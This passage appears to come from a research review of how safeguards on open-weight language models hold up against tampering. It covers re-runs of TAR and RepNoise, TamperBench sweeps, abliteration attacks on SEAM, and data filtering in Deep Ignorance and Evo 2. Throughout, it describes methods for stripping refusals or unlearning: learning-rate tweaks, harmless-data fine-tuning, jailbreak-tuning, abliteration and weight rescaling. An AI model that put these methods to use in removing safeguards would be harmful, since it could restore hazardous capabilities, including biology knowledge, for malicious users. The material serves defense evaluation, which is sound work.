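The researchers who reran TAR looked for the reason some attacks failed. During an unsuccessful attack, the model's error jumped sharply in the first few steps. The gradients at that point were extremely large, and the researchers suspect that the resulting updates damaged the model before the attack could recover anything. They then changed only the schedule for the size of the updates, so that the updates started smaller. The jump largely disappeared, and the attack recovered most of the lost score in repeated runs.

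Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a pattern compatible with this explanation: when an attack on TAR failed, the attacked model also did badly on harmless subjects. They considered this acceptable because keeping the model useful is the attacker's problem. But if TAR works by making careless fine-tuning ruin the model, a more careful attacker can avoid the damage. Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected their earlier training goal because it stopped attackers only in the first few steps, and the final method seems to depend partly on the same effect.

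Slightly changing the learning schedule is a simple attack. People who fine-tune models for ordinary purposes routinely adjust such settings when training is unstable. The original tests varied the settings, including the schedule, but missed a combination that worked reliably. Qi and colleagues conclude that authors who claim resistance to any fine-tuning must search the settings widely or limit the claim to the settings they searched.

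### Recovery from harmless data

Qi and colleagues also changed the training data, fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples. The model largely went back to answering harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, one that taught the model to adopt an obedient persona and one made up of ordinary instructions and replies. A hundred harmless examples could hardly have taught the model how to answer harmful questions, so the training meant to remove this ability must have left most of it in place.

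TAR's result is similar but less conclusive. Fine-tuning on text that TAR's designers had wanted the model to retain largely restored the model's score on the hazardous biology questions in WMDP. Qi and colleagues describe this text as irrelevant to the hazardous knowledge, but Tamirisa and colleagues say it consists of biology passages that a language model had classified as something other than cell biology. Some of these passages might help with the WMDP questions, and the attack went through the whole collection more than once. Some of the improvement could therefore be new learning.

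### The same questions in a chat format

TAR's first released model also contained more knowledge than its WMDP score suggested, even without tampering. In the usual WMDP test, the model receives a bare question, and a program checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as the next token. The TAR model scored about 25% on this test.

Llama 3 8B Instruct is a chat model trained on conversations with special markers around each message. In the first version of their paper, Qi and colleagues put the same questions inside these markers, as chat software does. The model then tended to reply in sentences, so its first token was no longer a reliable guide to its answer. The researchers had GPT-4o identify the chosen option from the full replies, and had people do the same as a check. The score was above 45% by either method.

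No one had attacked the model. Someone using it in an ordinary chat program could have obtained this knowledge, although the official test found none. Qi and colleagues could discover this because they had access to the questions, the model and its replies.

Tamirisa and colleagues had meanwhile found that one of the data sets meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities was contaminated. They announced this on the project's code page on October 14, 2024, and released a corrected model. According to the final TAR paper, the data set, which consisted of instructions and replies, contained a large amount of the material the model was supposed to forget. The training had thus preserved some of the hazardous knowledge in conversational form, which would explain why it reappeared in a chat format.

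When Qi and colleagues repeated the test on the corrected model, the chat format no longer raised the score. At the request of TAR's authors, they used the corrected model for their main results, including the fine-tuning runs that exceeded 60%.

### Side effects

A defense can score well on a safety test by damaging the model. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves note that a safeguard that replaced all the weights with noise would resist tampering perfectly. To show that TAR had kept the model useful, they relied on a general multiple-choice exam and reported a drop of about 12 points for the biology version.

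Qi and colleagues ran a wider set of tests. The last row of the table gives the share of harmful requests the model answered, so lower is better in that row.

| Test | Original model | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General exam (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School math problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Programming tasks (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
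| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 44.2% | 27.6% | 31.6% |
| Harmful requests answered (Sorry-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |

The model's score on the general exam fell moderately, but it almost completely lost the ability to solve school math problems. Qi and colleagues found that it often wrote nonsense. The general exam is multiple-choice, and a program can read the model's top-ranked letter without having it write anything, so the score didn't reflect most of the damage.

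The corrected model, trained without the contaminated data, retained less knowledge of hazardous biology than the first TAR model, but it also gave worse answers to basic biology questions. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and used an older language model, GPT-2, to measure how unnatural the answers looked. This measure, called perplexity, was 3.8 for the original model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one.

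Both TAR models also complied more often than the original model with other kinds of harmful requests. A developer who tested TAR only on WMDP would have missed this increase. Qi and colleagues suggest that TAR's training may have undone part of the model's earlier training to refuse.

These losses also limit the value of TAR's good result in Che and colleagues' tampering tests, because a company has little reason to release a model that often writes nonsense, however well it resists attacks.

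### How TAR's claim changed

Tamirisa and colleagues published the final version of their paper at ICLR in 2025. The title and method are the same, but the main claim is about a tenth as large as before.

| | First version, 2024 | Final version, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed resistance | Thousands of steps | Hundreds of steps |
| Example of the attacker's budget | 1,000 to 5,000 steps | 500 steps |
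| Number of attacks | Up to 28 | Up to 26 |
| Average WMDP biology score after attack, TAR | 31.3% | 35.2% |
| Average WMDP biology score after attack, RMU | 57.7% | 64.9% |

The abstract had also called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". It now says that progress on it is possible.

In an appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues credit the rerun and explain the change. After correcting the shuffling, they repeated a 1,000-step attack with five seeds. The attacker made no progress for about 500 steps in any run, but the results then varied by seed. They report that the resistance over 500 steps was consistent for nearly all of their attacks. They also ran each attack with three seeds for the new results, though they published the average instead of the worst result.

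The first version's analysis section had already disclosed that TAR was "currently not robust" to low-rank fine-tuning, and the figures show those attacks succeeding. But the abstract said without qualification that attackers could not remove the safeguard. It should have mentioned the exception, because low-rank fine-tuning is one of the most common ways to adapt a model. The defense may have failed against these attacks because the designers, when training the hazardous-knowledge version, simulated only attacks that changed the full set of weights.

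TAR's designers had expected that future work could easily fix the weakness, because adding a type of attack to the training had helped before. When they included an attack that combined harmless and hazardous text, the average score after attacks of that type fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This is good evidence that TAR can learn to resist an attack its designers know about, but weaker evidence that it can resist attacks they have not thought of.

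The narrower claim has some support. At 500 steps, TAR's average was about 30 points below RMU's under the same attacks. The final paper also shows that a user could fine-tune the biology version on economics texts, which raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7% and its WMDP score by only 2 points. Qi and colleagues attacked TAR for 1,000 steps, so their results refute the claim in the first version but do not settle the one in the second. Later attacks cast further doubt on that second claim.

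Qi and colleagues compare a claim of this kind to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, so a tester with the same tools and a clock can disprove it. "Hundreds of steps" is closer to such a rating than "thousands of steps" was, because it better matches what the authors could reproduce. To match the safe's rating, the claim would also have to specify the permitted tools, including whether low-rank fine-tuning is allowed, and apply to the worst run instead of the average.

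## Attack sweeps across fine-tuning defenses

The reruns covered only RepNoise and TAR. In 2026 several groups tested many defenses for open-weight models, using the same attacks and scoring for each defense, much as AutoAttack had done for image classifiers.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues ran their test suite, TamperBench, on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, each trained with a different defense (TAR, Circuit Breakers, ReFAT, CRL or LAT). The defenses' designers released all five models, so errors in reproducing the defenses can't explain the results.

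The suite has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might. Three fine-tune it on harmful examples, and three more use harmful examples written as jailbreaks, a method called jailbreak-tuning. The last attack changes the model's activations as the model runs, without changing its weights. For each model and attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings, for 7,560 trials in all.

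The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1. A language model judges whether each answer complies with the harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst attacks. Undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. CRL reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same Llama model without a defense. TAR did best of the five defenses, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's.

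One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21 models, but its average across the models was only slightly higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on harmful examples (0.84 compared with 0.82).

### The cap on lost ability

These scores count only trials in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that requirement, the search would favor settings that badly damage the model. For Qwen3-8B, the settings that maximized harmfulness under full fine-tuning cut its exam score from 59% to 18%. The model's answers may still look specific and convincing to the grader, but it has lost much of the ability that would make its help dangerous.

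MMLU-Pro alone is a rough but reasonable measure of ability here. When an attack lowered the MMLU-Pro score by a tenth or more, it also lowered scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

The cap works less well for a defense that has already damaged the model. TAR's released model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of its answers were marked wrong because of their format, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%. Because TAR started so low, an attacked TAR model stayed within the cap with a score of about 16%, while the cap ruled out a Qwen model at 18% as too damaged. TAR's high harmfulness score therefore overstates the danger.

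TAR also did better when Hossain and colleagues rescored the answers with a smaller model trained for grading. Its average score over the malicious attacks was 0.41, against 0.76 for the undefended model. The researchers treat this average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need to do. Neither grader tests TAR's best-known claim, which was about hazardous knowledge rather than willingness to answer.

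The researchers also trained seven defenses themselves on three models, using the default settings from the original papers. With Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD, average harmfulness ended within 0.04 of the undefended average on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10% but still left average harmfulness at 0.70 or more.

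Hossain and colleagues suspect that the training settings or the data, rather than the method, caused CTRL's poor result, because ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of data, without CTRL's selection of examples, did the same damage. The five released models are better evidence than these copies.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

Most of these defenses try to block harmful fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* whether an attacker needs to fine-tune at all. They focused on TAR and on SEAM, a defense that Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025.

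SEAM is meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. It minimizes cos(∇H, ∇B) − log H + λS, where H is the model's error on harmful answers, B is its error on ordinary text, and S is its error on refusals. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful answers moves the weights against ∇H. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when ∇H and ∇B point in opposite directions, and then every small step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary text. The − log H term raises the error on harmful answers before any attack, and the λS term keeps the model refusing.

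Kuo and colleagues' main attack, abliteration, compares the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts, finds a direction that separates the two, and removes that direction from some of the weights. Earlier research had found that refusals depend largely on such a direction. Abliteration doesn't follow the gradient ∇H, so it doesn't trigger SEAM's trap.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave a harmful answer before and after abliteration, on three public sets of harmful requests.

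| Test | No added defense | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

They also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. On its own, prefilling raised SEAM's rate to only 6–10%.

The abliteration figures favor the attacker. Kuo and colleagues made 96 differently edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version gave a harmful reply. This gives the grader 96 chances per request to make a mistake. If it wrongly marked 1% of harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes were independent, it would count 62% of requests that got no harmful replies as answered (1 − 0.99⁹⁶). Real mistakes probably cluster on the same requests, which would make the effect smaller.

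SEAM also failed with smaller budgets, so its failure doesn't depend on this way of counting. When the researchers used separate requests to choose five edits in advance, SEAM's rates were 69%, 95% and 90%. A single edit chosen this way gave 58% on BeaverTails and 84% on AdvBench, but only 8% on HarmBench. For TAR on BeaverTails, the best single edit gave 6%, barely more than with no attack.

How well TAR resists abliteration is unclear because the paper's figures disagree. For the full search on HarmBench, the results by budget give 77%, but the main results give 33%. On BeaverTails, a later experiment with a model of the same size and type gives 83%, but the main results give 26%. The model with TAR also complied with 29% of HarmBench requests before any attack, about four times the rate without the defense. Qi and colleagues had also found that TAR made the model more willing to answer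 some harmful requests.

Kuo and colleagues trained both defenses themselves, so the designers' own models might do better. To keep the comparison even, they trained SEAM on the data that TAR's designers had used. They trained TAR against simulated attacks of 4 to 16 steps, while the original hazardous-knowledge version had used up to 64.

SEAM's designers could also answer that they promised resistance to fine-tuning, not abliteration. That would protect their narrow claim, but it would not help a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights, since anyone who can fine-tune the weights can also edit them. Abliteration also did little damage to the model. An edit chosen in advance lowered SEAM's score on a general exam from 63.0% to 61.5%.

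### From "fail" to "erode"

A defense can also pass its authors' test because the simulated attacker stops too soon. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defenses for this weakness in *A Few Steps Further*. Between May and October 2026, they replaced the main experiment and changed the title to describe defenses that "erode" instead of "fail".

The May version relied on an adaptive attack, which lowered the model's error on harmful answers and on harmless instructions together to avoid changes that ruin the model. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning lowers only the error on harmful answers. The share of harmful answers rose by 20 to 74 percentage points for every defense on every model tested. The researchers concluded that defenses that survive ordinary harmful fine-tuning fail against adaptive attackers.

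Their appendix supported this only in part. They had also tested each defense against ordinary fine-tuning, using the attack settings published with that defense and no adaptation. Two of the defenses, SDD and VAA, already failed this test, and their harmful answers rose by 44 to 79 points. On Llama 3.1, SDD did worse against the ordinary attack than against the adaptive one.

CTRAP was a better example. The published attack raised the share of harmful answers by less than 8 percentage points on each model, and the adaptive attack raised it by at least 22. But the published attack used 500 examples, a tenth of them harmful, while the adaptive attack used 10,000 harmful examples and 10,000 harmless ones, so the extra training might have broken CTRAP even without the adaptive attack's new objective.

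The 74-point rise, the largest in the May version, came from a model trained to forget hazardous biology. Its designers had not trained it to refuse the general harmful requests in this test, so the result doesn't contradict their claims.

The current version drops the adaptive attack. Zloczower and colleagues now fine-tune the defended models only on harmful examples, making three passes through 9,000 of them and measuring harmfulness and ability at 21 points. They train the undefended models the same way. Testing six defenses on four models at three learning rates gives 72 defended runs.

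| | May 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Harmful and harmless examples together | Harmful examples only, for longer |
| Runs per case | Three seeds | One seed at each of three learning rates |
| Main comparison | The same defended model before the attack | Also an undefended model under the same attack |
| Effect on harmfulness | Up 20 to 74 points (share of harmful answers) | Up 0.372 on average (StrongREJECT score) |
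| Effect on general ability | Little change in nearly all cases | Large losses in some runs |
| Conclusion | Defenses fail against adaptive attackers | Defenses mostly delay or disrupt the attack |

The October attack is simpler, which makes it stronger evidence against most of these defenses. In May the researchers had argued that surviving harmful-only fine-tuning proves little, because a real attacker would use a cleverer attack. But harmful-only fine-tuning is often enough if the attacker keeps training. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended model's harmfulness.

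Zloczower and colleagues attribute these failures to how each defense represents its future attacker. Vaccine and VAA train the model to stay safe under small changes to its activations or weights. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single step of harmful fine-tuning. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text, so that learning real answers should damage its ability to follow instructions. In their explanation, nothing maintains the protection once an attacker has trained past the situation the defense prepared for. The results fit this explanation but don't prove that every defense of these kinds must fail.

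In all 72 defended runs, the model ended more harmful than it began. That count includes any rise, however small, so the defenses eroded but did not all fail completely. The 72 include the runs in which VAA kept harmfulness low at every point measured, which it did on one model, Zephyr-7B. In several other runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, a trade-off that some of the defenses were designed to cause.

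The new experiment has weaknesses that the old one lacked. It uses only one random seed, and Qi and colleagues had found that the same attack on TAR could succeed with one seed and fail with another, so VAA's good result on Zephyr may not hold with other seeds. The researchers also adapted the biology-unlearning method to teach refusals, a purpose its designers had not intended.

### New defenses, tested by their designers

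After their attacks, Kuo and colleagues built a defense, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). It simulates abliteration during training and teaches the model to stay bad at giving harmful answers afterwards. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but left fine-tuning's at about 77%. On a small Gemma model, it also raised wrongful refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%. Kuo and colleagues make modest claims for ART and acknowledge that no defense they tested fully solved the problem, but they tested ART mainly against the attack it was trained to resist.

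*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) also re-tests other people's defenses, then proposes a new one, PATCHER. PATCHER simulates a long fine-tuning attack and records the total change δ that the attack makes to the weights θ. It then trains the model to give safe answers both at θ and at θ + δ. Reusing the same δ for many updates saves enough computation to simulate longer attacks than TAR does.

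The designers report that PATCHER cut attack success on three benchmarks by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% relative to the next-best method. All three figures come from attacks using only one of the paper's three sets of harmful training data. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, one of those benchmarks, after fine-tuning on each set.

| Defense | BeaverTails data | PKU-SafeRLHF data | Toxic-DPO data |
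|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56% | 70% | 76% |
| Vaccine | 73% | 79% | 85% |
| Booster | 57% | 68% | 78% |
| TAR | 91% | 92% | 97% |
| PATCHER | 18% | 37% | 71% |

With the Toxic-DPO data, PATCHER's advantage over ordinary safety training shrinks from 38 points to 5. An attacker can choose the data, so 71% is the most important figure for this benchmark, though someone who read only the abstract would not expect it. PATCHER's supporting theory assumes that the attacker trains on the same data as the simulated attack.

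TAR and Vaccine did worse than ordinary safety training in every column. They may offer no protection when an attacker fine-tunes all the weights, or PATCHER's designers may have set them up poorly. The second explanation is plausible because researchers have little reason to tune a rival defense as carefully as their own.

### Examples and steps

Casper and colleagues found a gap between authors' and outsiders' results, but the two are measured in different units. Authors often report that their defenses withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defenses withstand several hundred fine-tuning steps in outside tests. Defenses that last longer tend to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

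A training step usually processes several examples. Zloczower and colleagues used eight per step, so 300 steps covered 2,400 examples. At that rate, a defense's authors could truthfully report that it withstood "thousands of examples" even if outsiders broke it after 300 steps. Hossain and colleagues cite the same comparison but give both figures in steps, which makes the gap look larger than the original wording supports.

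Some of the gap remains after conversion. At the same rate, tens of thousands of examples would be several thousand steps, still well beyond several hundred, and TAR's first claim was already in steps. But nobody can say how large the typical overstatement is until both sides use the same unit. Steps are also an imperfect unit, since one step may change all the weights a lot or a small added set very little. Casper and colleagues list tokens, computing power and human effort as other possible measures.

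### Whether raising the cost is enough

A defender could accept all of these results and still fairly say that the defense made the attack harder, which is the most any safeguard on open weights can do. But the defender needs to quantify how much harder. The natural measure is the minimum resources an attack needs to reach a given level of harmfulness without ruining the model, divided by the minimum needed to do the same to the undefended model.

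None of the 2026 studies reports that ratio. TamperBench fixes the size of the search and measures the harm. Zloczower and colleagues come closest because they track harmfulness during training. However, they scheduled each run's learning rate for the full length of training, so stopping a run at step 100 does not give the best possible 100-step attack. Their curves may therefore overstate how long a defense delays an attacker with little time.

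Even a large ratio may amount to little money. In the May version of the same study, one fine-tuning attack on a model of 7 to 8 billion parameters took about an hour on a single graphics processor. A defense that made the attack take ten times as long would raise that to ten hours. Without the defense, forty trials, the most TamperBench allows for one attack on one model, would take about 40 hours. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they doubt that anyone yet knows how to build in a meaningful barrier.

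Also, only one attacker has to remove a model's safeguards, because everyone else can download the modified model once it is uploaded. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and some share modified models for harmful uses. A defense that would discourage 99 out of 100 attackers working alone may have little effect once the hundredth uploads a modified model.

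The argument that defenses help by making attacks take more effort is stronger where someone can limit the attacker's resources. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can limit the training and screen the data. Hossain and colleagues approximated this with a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After they tuned Booster's settings for this situation, it cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B. Against the full-strength attack, every version they tried still reached a harmfulness of at least 0.82. Several of the defenses in TamperBench were designed for weaker attackers, so they may still be useful on a company's servers even though they failed on open weights.

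Safeguards may also help users who weaken a model's refusals by accident, which can happen when they fine-tune on harmless data. These users won't run 40 trials to find settings that break the safeguard. CRL helped somewhat in this case, lowering average harmfulness from 0.35 to 0.26.

Cost would matter more to a determined attacker if the attack needed something scarce, such as expert knowledge or dangerous data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether training data is a real obstacle. It is not one for abliteration, which needs only a few hundred ordinary prompts from public collections. The attacker doesn't have to supply harmful knowledge because the model learned it before anyone added the defense.

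## Filtered training data and the limits of proof

Developers can also try to keep a model from learning hazardous knowledge by removing hazardous text from the data before pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of documents. An attacker then has to teach the model the material, which should take more data and computing than reviving knowledge the model already had.

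The attacks on unlearning made filtering the training data look promising, because the ten examples that undid RMU would not restore knowledge a model never had. However, a developer can't apply this defense to a model that is already trained. To measure what filtering achieves, researchers also have to train a second model on the unfiltered data.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared language models trained on filtered text with one trained on unfiltered text. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

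Their filter starts with a list of technical terms that another language model drew up from the biology papers behind WMDP. It keeps documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining collection. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then selects which of the others to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

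Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so O'Brien and colleagues changed the test. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also built a version in which the model sees each option separately and is right if it assigns the correct one the highest probability. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance, while their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's.

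The main attack fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training, including one with Circuit Breakers. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid Circuit Breakers but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The published curves average two runs of full fine-tuning and two of low-rank fine-tuning, although an attacker would keep only the best result.

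O'Brien and colleagues disclosed several limits:

- The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions if the prompt included a passage containing the answer, as it would if the model had a search tool. Adding Circuit Breakers prevented this, but no defense they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage.
- Their attacks set only a lower bound on what a better attacker could recover.
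- Filtering seems to work for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as writing toxic text.
- The models are less capable than others of their size.

They also call 10,000 steps of fine-tuning "not a very large amount", since anyone equipped to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be the greater obstacle, and note that WMDP's data sets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

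Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of these attacks costs about $50 in computing if the attacker already has the text. O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the amount of fine-tuning their models resist, while Maiwald and colleagues present it as the most fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance.

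O'Brien and colleagues released their code and the models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but withheld the documents they had filtered out. Outsiders could therefore run the same attack on both kinds of model and compare the results.

### Equal outputs, different gradients

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues reported attacks on open-weight models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. Before some of the attacks, they rescaled the models' weights without changing their outputs.

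Models with different parameters can give identical outputs. Suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, and its output is a·b·x. The product ab is 1 when a = 1 and b = 1, and also when a = 4 and b = 0.25. The two versions give the same output for every x, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

Suppose an attacker wants the output to be 2 when x is 1, and measures the error as ½(ab − 2)². The gradient is (ab − 2)b for parameter a and (ab − 2)a for parameter b, so each parameter's gradient depends on the size of the other. The table shows one step of gradient descent, which subtracts 0.05 times its gradient from each parameter.

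| Starting values | Output before | Change in a | Change in b | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 |
| a = 4, b = 0.25 | 1 | +0.0125 | +0.20 | 1.81 |

After the same step, one version has covered 10% of the distance to the attacker's target and the other 81%.

Large language models contain similar products. Their attention layers, which determine how much each word affects the processing of another, multiply numbers computed from "query" weights by numbers computed from "key" weights. Multiplying all the query weights by some number and dividing all the key weights by the same number leaves the outputs unchanged. This rescaling takes a single pass over those weights and needs no data or training.

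Rosati and colleagues rescaled the strictly filtered model to learn faster and the unfiltered one to learn more slowly. They then fine-tuned the original and rescaled versions of both models on 1,173 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates, and tested them on another 100. The table gives averages over three runs, each with the questions in a different order, except in the last column, which gives the median.

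| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance results reported in *Deep Ignorance* "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". They add that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance after accounting for parameterization.

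### How much the rescaling test shows

The last row of the table best supports part of their argument. The unfiltered model was trained on all the biology text, yet after rescaling it learned more slowly than the filtered model. Slow recovery therefore doesn't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

Filtering may still have some effect. On the held-out questions, rescaling reduced the filtered model's disadvantage from about 15 points to 6. With only 100 questions and three runs, the remaining gap could be partly chance, but the results don't show that it disappeared. Rosati and colleagues never tried the faster scaling on the unfiltered model. An attacker would choose the best scaling for each model, and if the unfiltered one also sped up, the gap might widen again.

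The attack also differed greatly from the one in *Deep Ignorance*. It trained the model on test questions instead of scientific papers, and ran for 293 updates instead of 10,000. Because it used WMDP's original questions, the model may have learned to pick the longest answer. Even without rescaling, the filtered model needed only 25 more updates than the unfiltered one to reach 60% accuracy, and the researchers measured accuracy only every 25 updates. Filtering therefore gave little protection for rescaling to remove.

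All the runs used plain gradient descent with the same learning rate. In the two-parameter example, raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.4 would bring the slower version's output to 1.96 in one step. An attacker who tunes the learning rate may therefore get some of the benefit of rescaling without rescaling anything. Rosati and colleagues note that their formula for how rescaling changes learning holds for plain gradient descent, and that other training methods need a separate analysis.

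Their discussion section is more cautious than the introduction. It describes the result as a limit on what information removal can guarantee, "not on the usefulness of unlearning or filtering". Their experiments support this claim much better than the one in the introduction.

Rosati was also the first author of RepNoise, a defense that outsiders had broken, and has since worked on defenses that try to control how quickly a model can learn. Rosati may therefore have an interest in finding fault with filtering, but both models are public, so outsiders can check the result. O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly. The most useful next test would give both models the same search over scalings and learning rates, then repeat the longer attack on scientific papers.

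### What a guarantee would have to assume

Deeb and Roger had treated knowledge as removed if the weights contain no information about the answer. Rosati and colleagues also prove mathematically, independently of these experiments, that meeting this standard at release does not by itself guarantee slow recovery.

Their proof uses a model with one parameter, a, and output a·x, where x is either 1 or −1 and the right answer is x itself. The developer releases the model with a = 0, so its output is always 0 and carries no information about the answer. The error is ½(a − 1)², so the gradient at a = 0 is −1, and one step of size 1 sets a to 1, which makes every answer right. A guarantee of at least N steps of resistance for any model with no information about the answer would have to cover this one, so N could be at most 1.

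A model with zero information may also never recover through gradient descent. For example, a model with output a·b·x always outputs 0 when (a, b) is (0, 1) or (0, 0). Gradient descent reaches the right answer in one step from (0, 1), but it never changes the parameters from (0, 0) because both gradients are zero. An attacker could still set the parameters by hand.

A small experiment by Rosati and colleagues suggests why missing knowledge may be easy to teach. They trained a small language model to sort news stories by topic, then made it unlearn two of the topics. The model relearned them in about 250 updates. The same pretrained model without the news training learned them in about 75, and a model with random weights had not learned them after 1,000. General pretraining had made the topics quick to learn. The comparison isn't exact, because the model without news training was much worse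 at the other topics.

A filtered language model has also learned a great deal from general pretraining, including how to read scientific text and much of the biology surrounding the filtered material.

A guarantee of slow recovery is a claim about attacks as well as about the released model. Let τ(θ, A) be the number of steps that attack A needs, starting from the released weights θ, to bring the error on the harmful task below a chosen level. To guarantee that recovery takes at least B steps, a developer would have to prove that τ(θ, A) ≥ B for every attack A in a stated set.

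To prove that recovery must be slow, the developer would have to state which weights the attacker may change, which training methods and step sizes are allowed, what data the attacker has, and whether the attacker may rescale the weights first. The proof would then have to bound the progress of every allowed attack throughout training, since the gradients change as the weights do. Rosati and colleagues instead prove that recovery must be fast under certain conditions.

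Certified image defenses show that useful proofs are possible when the model is fixed and the attacker can make only small changes to its input. A developer who releases a model's weights can't impose similar limits on attackers. Even a valid guarantee against a wide set of fine-tuning attacks would not stop someone from putting the information filtered out of the training data into the prompt.

### Filtering in biology models

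In practice, developers have had to judge filtering by how much effort it takes in experiments to recover what was filtered out. The question is urgent for models trained on DNA or proteins, which are usually open-weight. According to the AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights.

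Evo 2 is an open-weight model that predicts and generates DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, out of its training data so that the model would not help anyone design viruses dangerous to people. They reported that it did poorly on the excluded viruses. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, re-tested the 7-billion-parameter version with a set of tests called BioRiskEval.

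They fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing viruses and measured how well it predicted the genomes of others. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor, the model predicted the genome of a held-out species about as well as it predicted harmless DNA from its original training data. The fine-tuning data included close relatives of that species. When the researchers held out a whole genus, a broader group, predictions improved only partially in one virus family after 1,000 steps and did not improve significantly in another after 2,000.

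They also tested whether the model could predict the effects of mutations by comparing its rankings with laboratory measurements. The correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, close to that of a protein model trained without such filtering. A linear probe on the original Evo 2 reached 0.159 without fine-tuning, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the model already contained the knowledge. But a similar probe on Llama 3.1, a language model for ordinary text, reached about 0.10, so much of the probe's score on Evo 2 may come from what it learned from its own training examples.

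Scale AI, where several of the researchers had worked, wrote in its summary that restoring "dangerous capability" took just 50 steps. Those steps restored Evo 2's ability to predict DNA sequences from a close relative, which is much less than an ability to design a dangerous virus. Scale AI acknowledges in the same summary that Evo 2's abilities are too modest and unreliable to be easily weaponized.

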